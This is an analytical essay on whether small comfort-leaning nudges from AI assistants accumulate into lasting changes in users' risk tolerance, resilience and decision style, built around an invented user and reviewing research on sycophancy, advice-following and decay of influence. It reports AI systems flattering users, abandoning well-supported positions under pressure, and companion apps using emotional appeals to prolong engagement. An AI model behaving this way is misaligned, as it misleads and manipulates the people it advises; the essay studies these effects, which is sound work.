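# Cumulative effects of AI assistants on users' risk tolerance, resilience and decision style

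## The question and the argument behind it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People use assistants to write, program and look things up, and increasingly to get advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought such advice in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations, and that more than three-quarters of those requests were about health, careers, relationships or money. Newsday reported in 2026, citing OpenAI's figures, that the share of ChatGPT messages the company classes as "self-expression" (casual chat, relationship advice, personal reflection) more than doubled from August 2024 to June 2026, to 9%. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbot products designed to invite this kind of talk, since they are built mainly for friendship,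 romance or emotional support.

The question is whether many small influences from AI assistants, each harmless alone, add up over months to a lasting change in the user. The three tendencies that matter most here are risk tolerance (how much uncertainty or possible loss a person accepts for a possible gain), resilience (the ability to keep functioning under difficulty and recover afterwards) and decision style (how a person usually makes decisions, for instance alone or on advice, promptly or after a delay). There is little direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found little longitudinal research on how sustained chatbot use affects people's autonomy.

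Ruth, an invented user, is a laboratory technician. In January she sees a job one grade above her own, meets five of its eight requirements and asks an assistant whether to apply. The assistant summarizes the gaps fairly and adds that other openings will come up once her current project is finished. In March a friend lets her down for the third time, and Ruth asks how to raise it. The assistant warmly suggests letting things settle and drafts a light message that leaves out the grievance. In May she fails the first assignment of an evening statistics course, and the assistant tells her that many students defer, that her tiredness makes sense and that the autumn intake is open. By the end of June she has not applied for the job or raised the grievance with her friend, and she has put off the course.

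A reviewer would find nothing wrong with those replies. A sensible friend might have written any of them, and sometimes waiting is the right advice. But each is a comfort nudge, a reply that favours reassurance, the familiar option or less immediate effort when other replies would also have been acceptable. A run of comfort nudges amounts to steering, a consistent influence on someone's choices in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

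Nobody could tell from Ruth's chat history whether she would have waited anyway. Nor could they tell whether, if a new opportunity came up in July and she had no assistant at hand, she would hold back more than she would have in January. Anthropic likewise concedes that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

### Five premises

The worry about Ruth is really a chain of five claims.

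| Premise | What it means for Ruth | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistants lean toward comfort | Replies to people in her position favour waiting more often than an even-handed adviser would | "Whether assistants lean toward comfort and whether people follow them" |
| 2. Users act on the lean | She puts off something she would otherwise have done | The same section |
| 3. The influence lasts between conversations | Part of January's effect is still there in March | "How small influences add up, fade or cancel out"; "What studies of chatbot users over weeks and months have found" |
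| 4. It spreads from single choices to dispositions | She grows more hesitant about matters she never raised with the assistant | "Changes in risk tolerance"; "Changes in resilience"; "Changes in how people decide and whom they ask" |
| 5. The change is large enough, and bad enough, to matter | The extra hesitancy makes a difference to her life and leaves her worse off | For size, "What studies of chatbot users over weeks and months have found" and "What research on recommender systems shows about long exposure"; for badness, "When a change in the user counts as harm" |

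In the fourth premise, a disposition is a person's lasting tendency, as opposed to a single choice or a passing mood. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what a user sees, as in a video feed. These systems are older than chatbots, so researchers have had more time to study them.

The full argument works only if every premise is true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a one in three chance. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

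The first premise is worth taking seriously even if no developer wants a timid user, because developers typically tune their models on users' preferences about single interactions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests that this may select for immediate gratification over longer-term wellbeing, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about systems optimised for short-term satisfaction. Ruth would probably rate each reply highly on the day she received it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a system can change what people want either on purpose or as a by-product of optimisation, which is why the definition of steering leaves out intent.

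The lean could also be toward more risk. Much of the available research concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions more than the case merits, so the direction of the effect depends on what the user already favors. Anthropic gives the examples of a model endorsing someone's idea of quitting their job the next day with nothing lined up, or praising an expensive purchase as money well spent on oneself. Such replies would push an impulsive person toward more risk. Evidence of sycophancy is therefore only partial evidence for premise 1, and users could drift in opposite directions while the average stayed the same.

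The closest published statement of the argument comes from Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They use the term "trajectory neglect" to mean that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use when it concentrates on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and isolated outputs. Their example is a user who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, yet across sessions the user keeps receiving support for the same interpretation. This is an illustration, and they do not claim that it happens in every system. They conclude only that a sample of acceptable replies does not establish that sustained use is safe. Such a sample does not show that it is unsafe either. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in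 *Long-term Measurements*, add that researchers have mostly looked for manipulation within a session, while subtler persuasion spread across sessions is harder to detect.

Users often describe the opposite of Ruth's case. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, found that they consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency. Another person in Ruth's position might have sent the application because the assistant made drafting it bearable. The study cautions, however, that feeling more capable may not translate into material effects or long-term capacity. Self-reports can also miss a decline in risk tolerance, because a person who has slowly become more cautious may feel that she has become more sensible.

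### Two meanings of "cumulative"

Suppose someone keeps 10,000 pounds in an account paying 1% a year because, each time the subject comes up, leaving it there for now seems fine. After ten years the account holds about 11,050 pounds. Invested at a steady 5%, the money would have grown to about 16,290. The gap of more than 5,000 pounds built up gradually, but the saver herself need not have changed. If she were offered the same investment in the tenth year, with no one advising her, she might take it as readily as she would have in the first.

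In this sense of the word, consequences add up while the person stays the same. In the other sense, the person herself changes. After years of hearing that waiting is fine, she turns down risks she would once have taken, including ones unrelated to savings. Strictly, a cumulative effect on a person is a change produced by repeated exposure that is larger than the change a single exposure leaves.

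Accumulated consequences require only the first two premises and a world in which delay causes losses. Ruth loses the higher salary whether or not her character has changed, and a single reply in January could have been enough to cause that loss. A change in Ruth herself also requires premises 3 and 4. The remedies differ too. Better advice next time would stop the accumulated losses from growing, but a changed person would carry her new caution into decisions she makes without any assistant, perhaps long after she stopped using one.

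Arguments that small effects matter in the long run often shift between the two senses. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* proposes that a correlation of 0.05, very small for explaining a single event, can be consequential "in the not-very-long run". This is easiest to accept for outcomes that add up, like money or missed deadlines, and much less obvious for dispositions, where people may habituate, push back or hear something different from a colleague. *Not all effects are indispensable* similarly objects that a single mechanism is unlikely to be the only influence on an effect outside the laboratory, so anyone who claims that effects accumulate has to show it.

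### How steering differs from its neighbours

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people's moral judgements more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and that these shifts persisted and even strengthened over at least two weeks. This gives premise 3 some support, since it shows that a brief exchange can have a lasting effect. It is weaker evidence about steering, which, unlike persuasion on one issue, has no specific topic. Ruth heard no argument for caution in general, and she may retain an argument about a particular moral question better than the tone of a reply about a job.

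Li and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean influence that undermines free choice by exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or concealing its purpose. For example, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which companion apps prolonged engagement by making emotional appeals when users said goodbye. The assistant's replies to Ruth don't exploit her vulnerabilities or conceal their purpose. It would be harder to say whether they were manipulative if a developer learned that comfort nudges kept people coming back and left them in place for that reason, because Ruth would see the same words.

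A user can be steered without being attached to the system. Bengio and colleagues describe emotional dependence in terms of intense need and craving and an unhealthy pattern of submission, which looks different from Ruth's few practical questions in six months. They report OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With some 700 million weekly users, that would be around a million people. If the steering argument is sound, it would apply to a far larger group, most of whom would not miss the product much.

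Loss of skill affects what a person can do, while steering affects what she is inclined to do. The standard example of skill loss comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues note that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. With steering, Ruth may write as good an application as ever and still not send it. Persistence involves both, because giving up early is partly a matter of ability and partly of temperament. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that brief AI help lowered both persistence and unaided performance, but left open whether the effects build up or weaken with months of daily use.

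### How researchers test claims like these

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomised trial with 1,364 US adults. Some discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, some with a neutral or a challenging one, and a control group had no chatbot. Assigning people to groups by chance makes the groups roughly similar in other ways, such as age, temperament and recent trouble at work, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. People usually prefer advice from friends and family to advice from an AI system, but this preference was weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

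Whether 0.37 points is a large difference depends on how much people's answers vary. A standardised effect, written *d*, divides the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. Psychologists customarily call a *d* of 0.2 small. Here *d* was 0.19, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group stood at about the 58th percentile of the neutral group, where the 50th would mean no difference. The same trial found lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 against 5.70. That difference is about half as many points, but *d* was 0.20 because people's answers varied less.

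Trials also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, that some behave differently because they know someone is logging their conversations, and that trials typically last weeks. Most are therefore too short to cover even six months of Ruth's life.

To study longer periods, researchers mostly use longitudinal surveys, which question the same people two or more times without intervening in their lives. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. A year is a far more useful span than three weeks, but the study lost nearly two-thirds of its sample. If the people who left were doing unusually well or badly, the results from those who remained are skewed.

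The harder problem is that heavy users chose their level of use rather than being assigned it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which 981 people used a chatbot in randomly assigned combinations of text or voice and conversation type. Differences between the assigned conditions in loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use were not clearly distinguishable from chance. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

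Heavy chatbot use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. Something else, such as a separation or a lost job, may also have left people both lonely and with more free time to use it. The correlation would look the same in each case. The null result cannot show that chatbot use has no effect, because everyone in the comparison used a chatbot.

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check which change came first, but the results conflict. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss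 of connection. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises a two-wave study by Huang and colleagues of 3,843 adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict anxiety or depression.

Even a survey that spans a year may not show the order of events. Zhang and colleagues found that people who engaged more with AI companions spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being, but all three measures in that comparison come from the follow-up questionnaire, so the comparison cannot show which changed first.

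## Whether assistants lean toward comfort and whether people follow them

The assistant comforted Ruth in three ways. It affirmed her by saying that her tiredness made sense, and it favoured caution by mentioning that other jobs would come up. It also spared her both the writing and an awkward conversation by drafting a message that left out the grievance.

An assistant's leanings toward affirmation, caution and removing effort tend to favor the same choice for a hesitant person, but different choices for other people. For example, an assistant affirms someone set on quitting his job tomorrow by applauding the plan, but shows caution by not applauding it. An assistant that writes a whole job application in a minute removes effort and so makes the bolder choice easier. Evidence for one leaning is therefore weak evidence for the others. Researchers have measured affirmation a great deal, caution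 less and the removal of effort hardly at all.

### Affirmation

Sycophancy is easy to spot when a model agrees that Nice is the capital of France, but personal advice has no correct answer to check against, so researchers compare models' advice with people's. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called ELEPHANT around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They asked eight models 3,027 personal questions and counted how often the models' replies, and answers written by people, protected the asker's face.

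| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures or empathises without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges, or suggests where it could direct | 87% | 20% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |
| Offers only coping or reflection, nothing that would change the situation | 53% | 17% |

The last row is the closest to a comfort nudge. One example from the benchmark is telling someone to breathe or talk things over when leaving a toxic relationship would be warranted. This row also has the least follow-up. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists the dimensions of the later version of ELEPHANT as validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement, which leaves out coping advice. The 53% therefore describes models from early 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o.

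In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often replies endorsed what the user had done, counting only replies that took an explicit position. The share was 39% for human answers to general advice questions, and eleven models averaged 47 percentage points more. According to The Decoder, which reproduced the chart from the published version, even the least affirming model was 38 points above the human figure. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models said the poster was not in the wrong.

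These gaps depend on who the humans are. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. For a fairer comparison, they had participants discuss a real decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The gap remained, with the AI adviser affirming the person's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations and the human adviser in 47%. But the human advisers rarely challenged anyone either (3% did, and none of the AI advisers). They mostly said less, about 65 words per conversation against 525. The realistic alternative to an affirming assistant may therefore be a friend who says little either way.

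Another objection to ELEPHANT is that it counts ordinary warmth as a fault. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored separately whether a model kept to the evidence and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages. Eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of 390 scenarios. The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position because the user insisted, without new evidence. Nearly all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so tests that check only that reply will miss most of them.

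Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a test model had already failed, so the 26% to 64% range does not measure how often models fail in everyday chats. About two-thirds of the failures were also mild enough to fix by changing a single clause. Still, separating warmth from agreement did not eliminate the sycophancy, and models failed most often in conversations about family and friends.

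When an assistant affirms a user, it supports what the user was already inclined to do. These figures therefore help explain why Ruth, who was inclined to wait, heard that waiting was fine, but they are not evidence that assistants generally lean toward waiting.

### Caution and inaction

An assistant leans toward caution only if it favours the safer course even when the user has no preference. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) looked for this lean in *AI as Decision-Maker* by giving 50 models five standard tests of risk preference, 100 times each. In one test, the model receives 10 dollars and may stake any part of it on a gamble, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. The gamble gains about 15 cents per dollar staked on average. Some models staked everything and others staked nothing.

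The researchers then trained five models further on 178 example exchanges that showed harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The average stake of Mistral, which started with the fewest safeguards, fell from $5.65 to $1.05. Even when told to be risk-loving, the retrained Mistral staked nothing, whereas the original staked $8.16. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score for ethical answers reduced risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

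This is good evidence that safety training can make a model more cautious as a side effect, since most of the examples had nothing to do with money. It is weaker evidence about the products people use. Mistral changed the most, but it is a small, old model, and its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so some of its caution may have been general pessimism. Among models the researchers had not retrained, a safety ranking accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in risk preference.

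A model's advice can also differ from its own choices. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split £97 between a person and a malaria charity, it gave the charity everything all 20 times. In conversation with people who faced that choice, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The researchers attribute this to the model accommodating the user's point of view. If such a strong preference can mostly disappear in conversation, a preference for safe bets might too.

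*Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models' answers to 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum with the highest-voted comments on those posts. The study scored the wording of each response for how strongly it favoured leaving over staying. The top comments averaged 0.58, while the models ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of commenters leaned toward leaving, often because of controlling behaviour or infidelity, the comments rose to 0.87 and the models only to between 0.34 and 0.57.

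The models recommended talking about the problem even when they had identified harm, so uncertainty about the facts does not explain the difference. On the 891 posts where all four models had classified the situation as harmful, their average was 0.39, against 0.64 for the comments. They also used words like "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did.

Van Nuenen cautions that the forum is an extreme baseline, because its voting rewards blunt verdicts, and that nobody should treat its advice as the correct answer. Instead of leaving, the models often suggested an open conversation with the partner, which is what Ruth avoided. That suggestion takes less courage to follow than "break up with him", but it would have taken Ruth more courage than sending the message her assistant drafted. The study therefore supports a lean toward keeping the relationship, which is a narrower finding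 than a lean toward the easiest option.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) offers some further support, finding that models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. But such dilemmas usually involve harming someone to prevent a greater harm, and reluctance to do that may be largely unrelated to putting off a statistics course.

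Cautious answers can also cause worry and extra work. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that overcautious answers about health can feed anxiety, for example by suggesting needless doctor's visits or symptom checks for unlikely dangers. Their test used only 21 questions and three chatbots, and two raters often disagreed about how to label the answers, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

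The clearest evidence against a lean toward comfort comes from investment advice. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and stated appetite for risk, and compared the answers with a low-cost global share index fund. Over 93% of the share investments the chatbots recommended were in US companies, against 59% in the fund. The chatbots also recommended putting more than half the money into single shares or actively managed funds, and their choices followed recent trends. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the researchers added as a check, showed the same pattern, with an even heavier concentration in popular sectors. Someone who followed this advice would have taken on more of several kinds of risk than an index fund carries.

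The chatbots gave cautious investors safer portfolios. Copilot, for instance, put over 46% of their money into government bonds. The comparison fund consists entirely of shares, and "risk" in these studies means concentration, trend-following and cost, so the results don't establish that assistants make investors bold. A nudge toward comfort can favour familiar options as easily as safe ones. The two are usually the same, but here the familiar option, well-known American technology companies, was the riskier one.

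Models also differ in how much risk they take. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models from 2026 play poker in sessions of 100 hands. The most cautious models chose to enter about 18% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%, and each model's style stayed roughly the same from session to session. Poker is very different from career advice, and the lesson from the charity experiment applies here too. But together with the spread that Ouyang and colleagues found, these results make it less likely that all assistants lean the same way. Even in relationship advice, where all four of van Nuenen's models leaned the same way, DeepSeek's score for leaving was nearly twice that of GPT-4.1-nano.

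### Effort

An assistant gives a comfort nudge when it recommends a plan that demands less of the user. Reducing the effort of carrying out a plan, such as by drafting a letter or finding a form, is not a comfort nudge and can have the opposite effect. For example, a ready-made job application can make someone more willing to apply.

ELEPHANT's figures on coping advice come closest to measuring whether assistants favour the easier course. Coping with a situation often takes less effort than changing it, although going to therapy or keeping a journal for a month takes more effort than sending a two-line text. To test this properly, researchers would have to estimate the time and discomfort involved in following the assistant's advice and compare them with what a sensible human adviser's recommendation would involve. Without that comparison, the claim that assistants systematically pick the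 easier course remains a reasonable guess.

### How training could produce a lean

Developers commonly tune an assistant on comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant, though nobody asked for it. Suppose raters choose the more reassuring of two acceptable replies 55 times out of 100. Training rewards whichever reply has the higher predicted score, so if reassurance reliably adds a little to the score, the assistant can end up reassuring people almost every time.

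There is some evidence for each step. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined for ELEPHANT, the preferred replies showed more of the sycophantic behaviours, and participants in their later experiments rated sycophantic replies higher in quality. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after a public outcry over how much it flattered people. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

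The episode shows that approval of single replies can push a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want. The developer corrected the problem within days because users complained about the blatant flattery. They would have no reason to complain about a slight tilt toward advice to wait until the autumn.

Users' approval alone does not explain assistants' caution, because a user who wants to take a risk will presumably approve of encouragement. Safety training is the likelier source, as Ouyang and colleagues' experiment suggests. Van Nuenen names it as one plausible cause of the reluctance he found, alongside training data and general product design. The two pressures conflict when the user is impulsive, but both favor caution when she is hesitant, because the cautious reply is also the one she hopes to hear. If assistants do steer people toward comfort, hesitant users like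 Ruth should be the most exposed.

Instructions can change how much an assistant leans toward comfort. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failure fell from 27% to 3%. But the same instructions made models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from about 5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both firmness and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in four models without making them colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result shows that such an improvement is possible but is weaker evidence of what would happen in general use. Even so, whether an assistant leans toward comfort is partly its developer's decision, and current measurements may not hold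 for next year's models.

### Whether people act on the advice

The second premise holds only if people act differently because of what an assistant told them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

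However, 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, since it gave advice in the conversations about hobbies too. The difference of 16 percentage points better indicates what was distinctive about the personal conversations, but it does not measure how far advice changed behaviour, because the two groups received different advice about different things. Neither figure shows what people would have done without the chatbot. For example, a man who has already decided to start running, and hears from GPT-4o that running is a good idea, can truthfully report that he followed its advice.

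Two findings suggest that the advice influenced what people did. People were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which is hard to explain if they were only carrying out existing plans. They also followed demanding advice about as often as easy advice, so they do not seem to have mainly picked the easy suggestions. The measure of demand combined how consequential the recommended action was, how hard it would be to undo and how much time it would take. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers did not randomise how surprising or demanding the advice was.

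The second detail means that advice could lead a hesitant user either to act or to wait. Ruth might well have applied for the job if an assistant had recommended it. But advice to wait is different because a person can follow it by doing nothing, and she will seldom remember it later as advice she took.

The trial found no lasting gain in well-being. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. On short questionnaires for anxiety and depression, about 6% to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse, with no clear difference between the groups. This is mildly reassuring, but only for a single 20-minute conversation with extra filtering of harmful replies. The results also mean that people may act on an assistant's advice without benefiting much.

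Maier and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Some of their 572 participants advised others. The rest each decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

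This null result is useful but imprecise. The published margins of error imply that AI advice could have done anything from cutting the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. The researchers calculated that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence. The evidence for no difference between AI and human advice was stronger, at about 5 to 1.

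The trials conflict less than their headline results suggest, partly because self-reports can be inaccurate. People may misremember what they did or tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. The charity experiment shows that people's opinions and behaviour can differ widely. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more convincing than the human one (*d* = 0.91, a large difference by convention), yet they donated about the same amount.

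Affirmation may explain more of the conflict. People will rate an adviser that mostly endorses what they already intend as persuasive and will usually "follow" its advice, but it will change very little of what they do. On that reading, one would expect both results from a sycophantic assistant, and the 75.6% is not evidence that it steered people. The tasks also differed. Most people have some idea of how generous they are before anyone advises them, but someone with a health worry or a difficult manager may not know what to do, which leaves more room for influence.

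An affirming assistant could still affect people by leaving out what another adviser would have said. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and half used one that was not. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person less often.

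This experiment is the best evidence that an assistant's lean toward comfort can change what people intend to do. Apologising is awkward and might go badly, and participants were less inclined to do it after one conversation with an assistant that took their side. But they reported their intentions right after the chat, and the experiment did not track whether they later apologised.

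## How small influences add up, fade or cancel out

The third premise concerns the weeks after a conversation. How much Ruth has changed by June depends heavily on how fast the effect of each reply fades, and there is little evidence on this for AI assistants.

### A simple model

Suppose x is how far a user's disposition has moved from its starting point, in standard deviations (SD). Each conversation adds a nudge, e. Between one conversation and the next, a share k of the accumulated shift fades. This share is the decay rate. Then:

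x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + e

At first the shift x is small, so little of it fades and x grows by almost the full e with each conversation. The loss, k · x, grows with x until it equals e. From then on, each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one, and x stays at e/k.

The table shows the total shift, in SD, if a user has five conversations a week and each one nudges them by 0.01 SD. A nudge of that size is far too small to detect in one person.

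| Decay rate per conversation | After one month (20 conversations) | After six months (130 conversations) | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.30 | No limit |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If caution follows a bell curve, a shift of 1.30 SD would move an average user to about the 90th percentile, while 0.20 SD would move her only to the 58th. With no decay, two years of such use would shift her by 5.2 SD, making her more cautious than practically everyone else. That can't be right, so something must slow the growth, though it isn't known by how much.

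A one-month trial can hardly distinguish a decay rate of 1% from one of 5%. After 20 conversations, the resulting shifts differ by only 0.05 SD, and detecting that difference would take thousands of participants. After six months, the difference is 0.53 SD.

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants chatted with an AI about ten times. Those given a sycophantic AI and those given a neutral one ended up 0.19 SD apart in their preference for human advice. That gap could arise if each chat added 0.019 SD and none of it faded, or if each chat added 0.043 SD and 20% of the accumulated effect faded between chats. Over 130 chats, the gap would grow to about 2.5 SD in the first case but level off at 0.21 SD in the second, barely above the trial's result.

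The number of relevant conversations matters as much as the decay rate. Ruth asked only three questions of this kind in six months, so at 0.01 SD each they could have shifted her by at most 0.03 SD. Anthropic's figure of 6% for personal guidance would imply about eight such conversations out of 130, which could produce a shift of at most 0.08 SD. Some people ask for guidance far more often than that, and help with work may also nudge them. But a typical user's disposition will change very little unless each nudge is considerably larger than 0.01 SD.

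The formula also assumes that every nudge points the same way. Suppose 60 of every 100 replies lean toward comfort and the other 40 lean equally far toward boldness. The average nudge is then 0.002 SD, and every figure in the table shrinks by four-fifths. Assistants differ so much in their attitude to risk that someone who uses several of them, or asks about both investments and relationships, may receive nudges that largely cancel out.

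The other simplifications are that e and k never change, that the user doesn't influence what comes next, and that nothing else in her life affects her. All three are false, and relaxing them can make the eventual shift larger or smaller.

### Habituation

People often respond less to something the more they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. The first time an assistant tells Ruth that her tiredness makes sense, she may feel relief, but by the fortieth time she may skip that sentence.

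Habituation reduces e, the size of each nudge. If each nudge is 2% weaker than the one before and nothing decays, the shift reaches 0.46 SD after 130 conversations and never exceeds 0.50. Decay also makes the shift level off, but it would gradually erase the shift if Ruth stopped using the assistant, whereas with habituation alone the shift would remain. Researchers who find a plateau in a trial therefore have to stop the exposure to learn which process caused it. The section "What studies of chatbot users over weeks and months have found" covers habituation to warm chatbots.

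The accumulated effect of repeated messages can persist even when people react less to each new one, as a long series of trials on household electricity use shows. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) studied 234,000 US households. Some received regular letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. After about two years, the letters stopped for a randomly chosen part of this group and continued for the rest.

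At one site with daily meter readings, households cut their consumption within days of each early letter and then let it rise again. Those who received a letter every three months lost about half of the initial saving within two months. After four letters, the immediate reaction to each new one was less than a fifth of its original size.

The total saving grew from between 0.44 and 0.64 kilowatt-hours a day in the first year to between 0.64 and 0.85 in the second, although someone who saw only those reactions would have concluded that people were ignoring the letters. In the years after the cut-off, households that still received letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped, so even after two years they had not fully habituated.

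### Habit, and things that look like it

The same trials suggest that repetition can lower the decay rate. Once the letters stopped, the saving faded by only 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times slower than between the early letters. Spread over 260 conversations a year, that would be a decay rate below 0.1% per conversation, and little would fade in six months. If assistants' influence behaves this way, projections that use a decay rate measured in the first few weeks will underestimate the long-run shift.

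In *How Long Do Treatment Effects Last?*, Allcott and Rogers use "durability" for an effect that lasts while the treatment continues and "persistence" for one that remains after the treatment ends. A trial in which everyone keeps chatting until the last day can measure only durability.

One explanation for the persistence is habit. People who have spent two years switching off the lights when they leave the house may keep doing so without a reminder. But an electricity meter measures only a household's consumption, so its readings can't show whether the savings come from habits or from equipment such as efficient light bulbs.

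*Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of changed habits from that of changed equipment by studying homes whose residents moved out after receiving letters about their energy use. The letters stopped when the resident left, but the meter went on recording the next resident's use. Across 38 experiments and nearly 140,000 movers, the letters had cut consumption by 2.1% in the long run, and 52% of that saving stayed with the home after the move. The new residents had not acquired the previous residents' habits, so the remaining saving probably came from equipment, such as efficient bulbs and draught-proofing. This reasoning assumes that the letters did not influence who moved in or out, which the researchers' checks broadly support.

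Habit still accounted for about half of the electricity saved, and for most of it in rented homes. But similar nudges have mostly faded where people have nothing to install. Brandon and colleagues report that comparisons with other people raised charitable giving, saving, tax compliance and voter turnout in the short term, but that these effects did not outlast the nudges. Conversations with an assistant leave no installed equipment to prolong their effect, so the slow fading in the electricity trials is probably a poor guide to how long their effect on a disposition lasts.

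They do have other lasting effects. By July, for instance, someone else has the job. A researcher who tracked only Ruth's choices could easily mistake these accumulated consequences for a change in her disposition. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to offer her a new choice that her earlier decisions had not affected, much as Brandon and colleagues looked at the home after its resident had left.

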